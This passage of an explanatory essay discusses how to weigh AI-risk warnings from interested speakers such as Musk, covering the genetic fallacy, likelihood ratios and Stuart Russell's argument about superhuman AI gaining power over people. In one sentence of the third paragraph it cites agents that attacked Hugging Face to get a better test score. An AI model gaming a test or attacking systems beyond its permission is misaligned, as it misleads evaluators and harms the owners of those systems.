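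The other mistake is to reject the claim because the speaker is rich or has something to sell. Philosophers call this the *genetic fallacy*, judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. If the reader learns that Musk would have given the warning whether or not the danger was real, his ratio in the calculation above becomes 1 and her estimate stays at 5 per cent. If she drops it to zero, she is treating his motive as evidence that the world is safe. To go below 5 per cent, she would have to think that he is more likely to warn people when there is no danger than when there is.

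It is sometimes reasonable to judge a warning by its source. When a speaker offers no reasons, people can assess only his reliability, so it was fair to give the bare figure from March 2025 little weight. Once he offers an argument, people should judge the argument. Stuart Russell said in 2023 that systems more intelligent than people would have more power over the world than people do, just as people have more power than other species. Musk's point about the chimpanzees is the same argument, and its strength doesn't depend on whether a billionaire or a professor makes it.

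Both versions also have the same weakness. People design AI systems, test them and decide which ones to keep, but chimpanzees did none of that with human beings. Russell would reply that designing a system doesn't guarantee that it will pursue the goals its designers intended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to get a better test score are an example. Readers can follow this disagreement without knowing how wealthy the people involved are.

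One practical test is to read a warning first without the author's name and then with it. An argument that seemed weak without the name shouldn't become more convincing because its author is famous. If it seemed strong, learning that Musk wrote it is a reason to check the facts he relies on, but not to dismiss the argument.
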